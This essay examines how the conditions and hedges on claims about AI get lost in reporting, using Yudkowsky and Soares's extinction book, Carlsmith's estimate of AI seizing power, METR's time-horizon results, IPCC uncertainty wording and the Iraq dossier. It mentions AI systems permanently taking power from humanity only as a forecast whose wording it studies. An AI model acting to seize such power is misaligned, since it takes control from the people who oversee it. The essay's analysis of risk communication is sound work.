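The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim. "It" is superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses every human at almost every mental task. The full sentence in the book limits the claim to superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know when this will happen, but they think the outcome is easy to predict. *Book Review*, a long and largely favourable review, quotes both passages and suggests one change, adding "probably" before "dies".

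Putting the condition in the book's title only partly protected it. According to Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, the authors believe that AI research will "inevitably" produce superintelligent machines, which will "inevitably" kill everyone. The second claim fits the book, but the first removes the "if". The authors do expect someone to build superintelligence eventually unless something changes, but they wrote the book to persuade people to prevent that. UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025) kept the condition, "if things continue apace, unchecked", but softened the conclusion to a machine whose goals are "unlikely to be compatible" with human life.

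The long sentence did better when writers copied it. *Book Review* and Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, on a University of Texas website, both quote it with its conditions. When a claim and its conditions are in the same sentence, a careful writer can quote it accurately, though others may still paraphrase it badly.

A condition can also survive but be too vague for readers to know what would satisfy it. Raemon (2025), in *The title is reasonable*, defended the book's claim as narrow because it covers only AI built with something like current methods. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that the claim is clearly meant more broadly. He expects AI systems to do a huge amount of research before anyone builds superintelligence, so the methods will probably have changed by then. The claim needs a stronger argument if it still applies after such changes, and otherwise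 it has little bearing on the likely future. Raemon accepted that people could reasonably disagree about how different the methods would have to be.

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, understood the book to be defending a probability of death above 98%, which he thought was far too confident for something so complicated and unfamiliar. He considered a probability above 20% much easier to defend and high enough to support many of the same conclusions. A thoughtful reader who rejects the 98% may reject the rest of the book with it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) treat the book as the nearest thing to a standard case for AI doom, and their title, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, suggests they think nothing could prove it wrong. They also have a stake in the argument, because critics have accused their own work of endangering the world.

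Soares's best argument for bluntness is that hedged warnings can leave out what the speaker is sure of. In a post that Raemon copied into the discussion, Soares found it weird that people building AI would give it a 25% chance of killing everyone without adding that the world would be better off if everyone, including them, had to stop. Someone may be unsure of the number but certain that the risk is unacceptable, and a listener who hears only the doubt will miss this. But some people who give 25% don't think a halt would help, because a badly designed one could make things worse. They would misrepresent their views if they adopted Soares's wording.

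Soares's evidence that bluntness works is thin. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he reports that five of the seven national security professionals his team approached gave the book strong praise before publication. Most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment, and celebrities seldom answered. This shows that some serious people will publicly support a blunt warning, but not that a hedged version would have done worse. He also describes a disagreement over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. Soares thought the bill had failed to make politicians see an extinction threat, while a friend who had helped write it thought it should have been slightly milder. Each took the veto as support for his own view, and Soares acknowledges that it doesn't show which of them was right.

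Surveys of the public offer little evidence that blunt extinction warnings work. *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, tested messages on 1,063 people and favours warnings about dangers closer to home, such as those to jobs and children. This is a reason to choose another subject for some audiences, but it doesn't show that hedging an extinction warning would make it more effective.

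These positions conflict less than their supporters sometimes suggest. A writer can bluntly state a conclusion she is sure of, include the condition it depends on, and leave out a probability she can't justify. The positions do conflict when she isn't sure, because a blunt statement is then an exaggeration, and neither a longer format nor a more exact number will fix it.

### Measures that writers have tried

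Including a caveat in the press release is the measure with the most data behind it, all from health news. Stories were more likely to include a caveat if the release did, with no clear loss of coverage, but press officers rejected many of the changes that Adams's team suggested. Scientists who approve their own releases can insist on the caveat.

A limit can go inside the main noun phrase instead of in a separate caveat. A writer can drop a separate caveat by not copying it, but has to edit the phrase to turn "software tasks" into "tasks". METR put a limit in the phrase when it added "Software" to the title of its time-horizon paper. The title of its coding trial has three such limits, but sceptics still overstated the result. Writers tend to shorten long noun phrases, so one familiar word is probably more likely to survive than four technical ones. No experiment has compared the same limit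 inside and outside the noun phrase.

**A study can list what it does not show.** The coding trial included such a list, and it didn't prevent the misreading either. METR's similar note on time horizons appeared about ten months after the original paper, when people had already grown used to the wrong interpretation. These lists mainly help people who already want to check a claim, including journalists and anyone writing a correction. MIRI planned a similar online reference for its book, to cover the complexity that a popular book would have to leave out. The online *Resources for Part II* states that the book's extinction scenario "isn't a prediction", but a reader who never visits the website won't see that label there.

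A scenario can give its authors' median forecasts beside its date. *AI 2027* could have used a subtitle to explain how its authors' medians differed from the year in the title, but that clarification came only after newspapers had reported a retreat. James van Geelen could likewise have printed the probability of his economic scenario at the top of the memo, instead of giving it on a podcast days later.

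**Fast public correction** helps most before other outlets have copied a story. *Best practices for risk communication* notes that a wrong message is nearly impossible to remove once it is public. Vice corrected its drone story within a day, but earlier versions kept circulating. The response to Anthropic's lattice papers went better because cryptographers assessed the results quickly enough for The Record to put their reassurance in its headline. However, the headline left out their warning that the attack would probably improve. Corrections are also short, so their writers should decide in advance which limit to keep.

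### Rules that institutions have adopted

The UN's climate panel gives its authors a standard scale of probability words and a separate five-step scale of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Confidence depends on how much good evidence there is and how consistent it is. Authors can therefore distinguish an unlikely event that scientists understand well from one whose probability they can barely estimate, which "a 5% chance" can't do by itself.

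The panel's 2010 guidance also ties the precision of a claim to how much is known. Where scientists understand a process poorly, authors should describe what it depends on without giving a number. If they know only whether something will rise or fall, they should give the direction. They should give a range or a probability only when the evidence supports one. When one finding depends on another, the guidance suggests assessing the certainty of the cause and the effect separately.

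Those rules would suit AI forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would determine how precise a claim may be, but forecasters could still use probabilities. The rules would also separate "How likely is AGI by 2030?" from "How likely is catastrophe if it arrives?" Readers often misunderstand the official words, so these need numbers printed beside them. The panel also relies on large teams of authors and several rounds of review, which a blogger or a small forecasting group doesn't have.

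Britain learned about missing caveats from a dossier on Iraq's weapons that the government published in September 2002, based on assessments by its Joint Intelligence Committee. In March of that year, the committee had warned that intelligence on the subject was "sporadic and patchy". The dossier didn't make such warnings clear, and in its foreword Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion.

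In July 2004, a review led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, called the missing warnings "a serious weakness" and concluded that the dossier had put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear. The review found no deliberate distortion, and it judged that the dossier had gone to the outer limits of the available intelligence but not beyond them. Like many news stories about research, the dossier could mislead people without containing an invented fact.

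One of the dossier's best-known claims was that Iraq could deploy some of these weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The dossier did not explain that the report behind this claim was thought to refer to short-range battlefield weapons. The next day, *The Sun* ran the headline "Brits 45mins from doom" over a story about people in Cyprus. Butler's team concluded that the committee should not have included the claim without stating what it was believed to refer to.

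The review recommended that the committee state any serious limitations of the intelligence alongside its main judgements. It also called for a clear separation between assessing evidence and arguing for a policy, because the committee's name had lent authority to a document that the government was using to make a case. AI research often lacks that separation. A company may test its own product, and a group that forecasts AI progress may also campaign for regulation. Their findings can still be right, but an outside body such as METR is better placed to decide which limitations belong alongside the main result.

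### What journalists and readers can do

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, examined more than 50 articles from five outlets, including *The New York Times* and CNN. They sorted the errors into false comparisons between AI and people, exaggerated or untestable claims, uncritical use of interested sources, and neglect of limitations. Five of the 18 pitfalls describe ways in which a story loses or weakens a limit:

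| Pitfall | What the journalist can do |
|---|---|
| The story makes a claim that the study doesn't support | Compare the headline with the study's own conclusion |
| The story omits the tool's limitations | Ask the researchers what the result doesn't show |
| The limitations come at the end | Put the most important one beside the main claim |
| The story presents experts who explain the limitations as "skeptics" | Report the limitation as part of the finding |
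| A performance figure has no margin of error or explanation | State what the test measured and how precise the result is |

In 2019, CNN reported in a headline that AI "may be as effective as medical specialists at diagnosing disease". The study behind it found that fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices. An expert quoted at the end of the article called this the study's real message. The headline included the hedge "may", but the journalist put the more important limitation where few readers would see it.

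The list is itself biased, because Kapoor and Narayanan were looking for hype. They describe no pitfall for understating what AI can do or for dropping "at least" from an estimate of risk. Some of the advice is also out of date. Their first pitfall includes implying that AI systems may soon act without human supervision. Agents now complete many hours-long tasks unaided, so a journalist who followed that advice strictly would have missed one of the main developments since 2022. A good checklist should make journalists check whether a lost qualifier makes AI's capabilities or risks seem either larger or smaller than the source claimed.

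Checklists may help most at the moment of writing, as the on-screen reminder did in Graeber's experiment. A newsroom could require an answer to "How sure is the source, and under what conditions?" before an editor writes the headline. Someone who asks an AI system for a summary can likewise tell it to preserve the source's level of certainty, conditions and scope, though this won't prevent every error.

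Readers can't check every paper, but they can catch most of the dropped qualifiers described so far by asking a few questions. Did this happen, or did someone imagine or stage it? What has to be true before the claim applies? Which tasks or people does it cover? If the answers aren't in the story, readers can look for the source's own summary before they share the story.

### Two claims at three lengths

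Carlsmith's argument provides a conditional claim about risk, and METR's November 2026 report provides one about capability. Here is the first in 100 words:

In a 2021 report, Joe Carlsmith considered AI systems that make plans and outperform the best people at work that brings power. If companies can build such systems by 2070, have strong reasons to, and find safe versions much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, his figures imply about a 25% chance that AI will permanently take power from humanity by then, with catastrophic results. His overall estimate, which allows for the possibility that those conditions don't hold, was about 5%, and he raised it above 10% in 2022. These are one person's rough guesses, and they leave out other AI dangers.

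In 25 words, it becomes:

> If powerful AI is feasible, in demand and very hard to make safe, one analyst's 2021 figures imply a 25% chance of catastrophe by 2070.

And in eight:

> AI catastrophe far likelier if safety proves hard

Every version needs the "if", whatever its length. Without it, readers would mistake the 25% for Carlsmith's estimate of the total risk, which was 5%. The 25-word version also keeps "one analyst's 2021 figures" so that readers know the number is an old personal estimate. Eight words can't explain whose number it is and what it assumes, so the eight-word headline omits it and gives only the direction of the change. Carlsmith's figures support that direction, because once the first two premises hold, learning that safe systems are much harder to build raises the chance of catastrophe from about 10% to 25%. An editor may find this headline dull and prefer "AI has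 25% chance of causing catastrophe", but that is wrong because it drops the "if".

The capability claim in 100 words is:

> In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported that the best public AI models succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. The tasks have checkable answers and are mostly in software and AI research. Models do worse on messier work and still fail at some shorter tasks. The 27 hours is how long people need, and a model usually finishes faster. The figure is rough, and it doesn't mean companies can leave a model to work unsupervised for a day. It will soon be out of date, because the length of task that models can handle at this success rate doubles about every 3.6 months.

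In 25 words:

> METR found that the best public AI models succeed half the time on checkable software and research tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours.

And in eight:

> AI completes half of three-day software tasks tested

Here the success rate and the kind of task have to stay. Without "half" and "software", the headline would suggest that AI can reliably do three days of anyone's work. "Three-day" means three working days of about eight hours, which rounds the 27 hours down slightly. "Tested" shows that other software tasks might give a different result. The short versions can omit the warning about unsupervised work, because a reader who knows that the model fails half the time is unlikely to leave it alone for a day. They can also omit the doubling time, but a writer who quotes them a year later needs to add the date.
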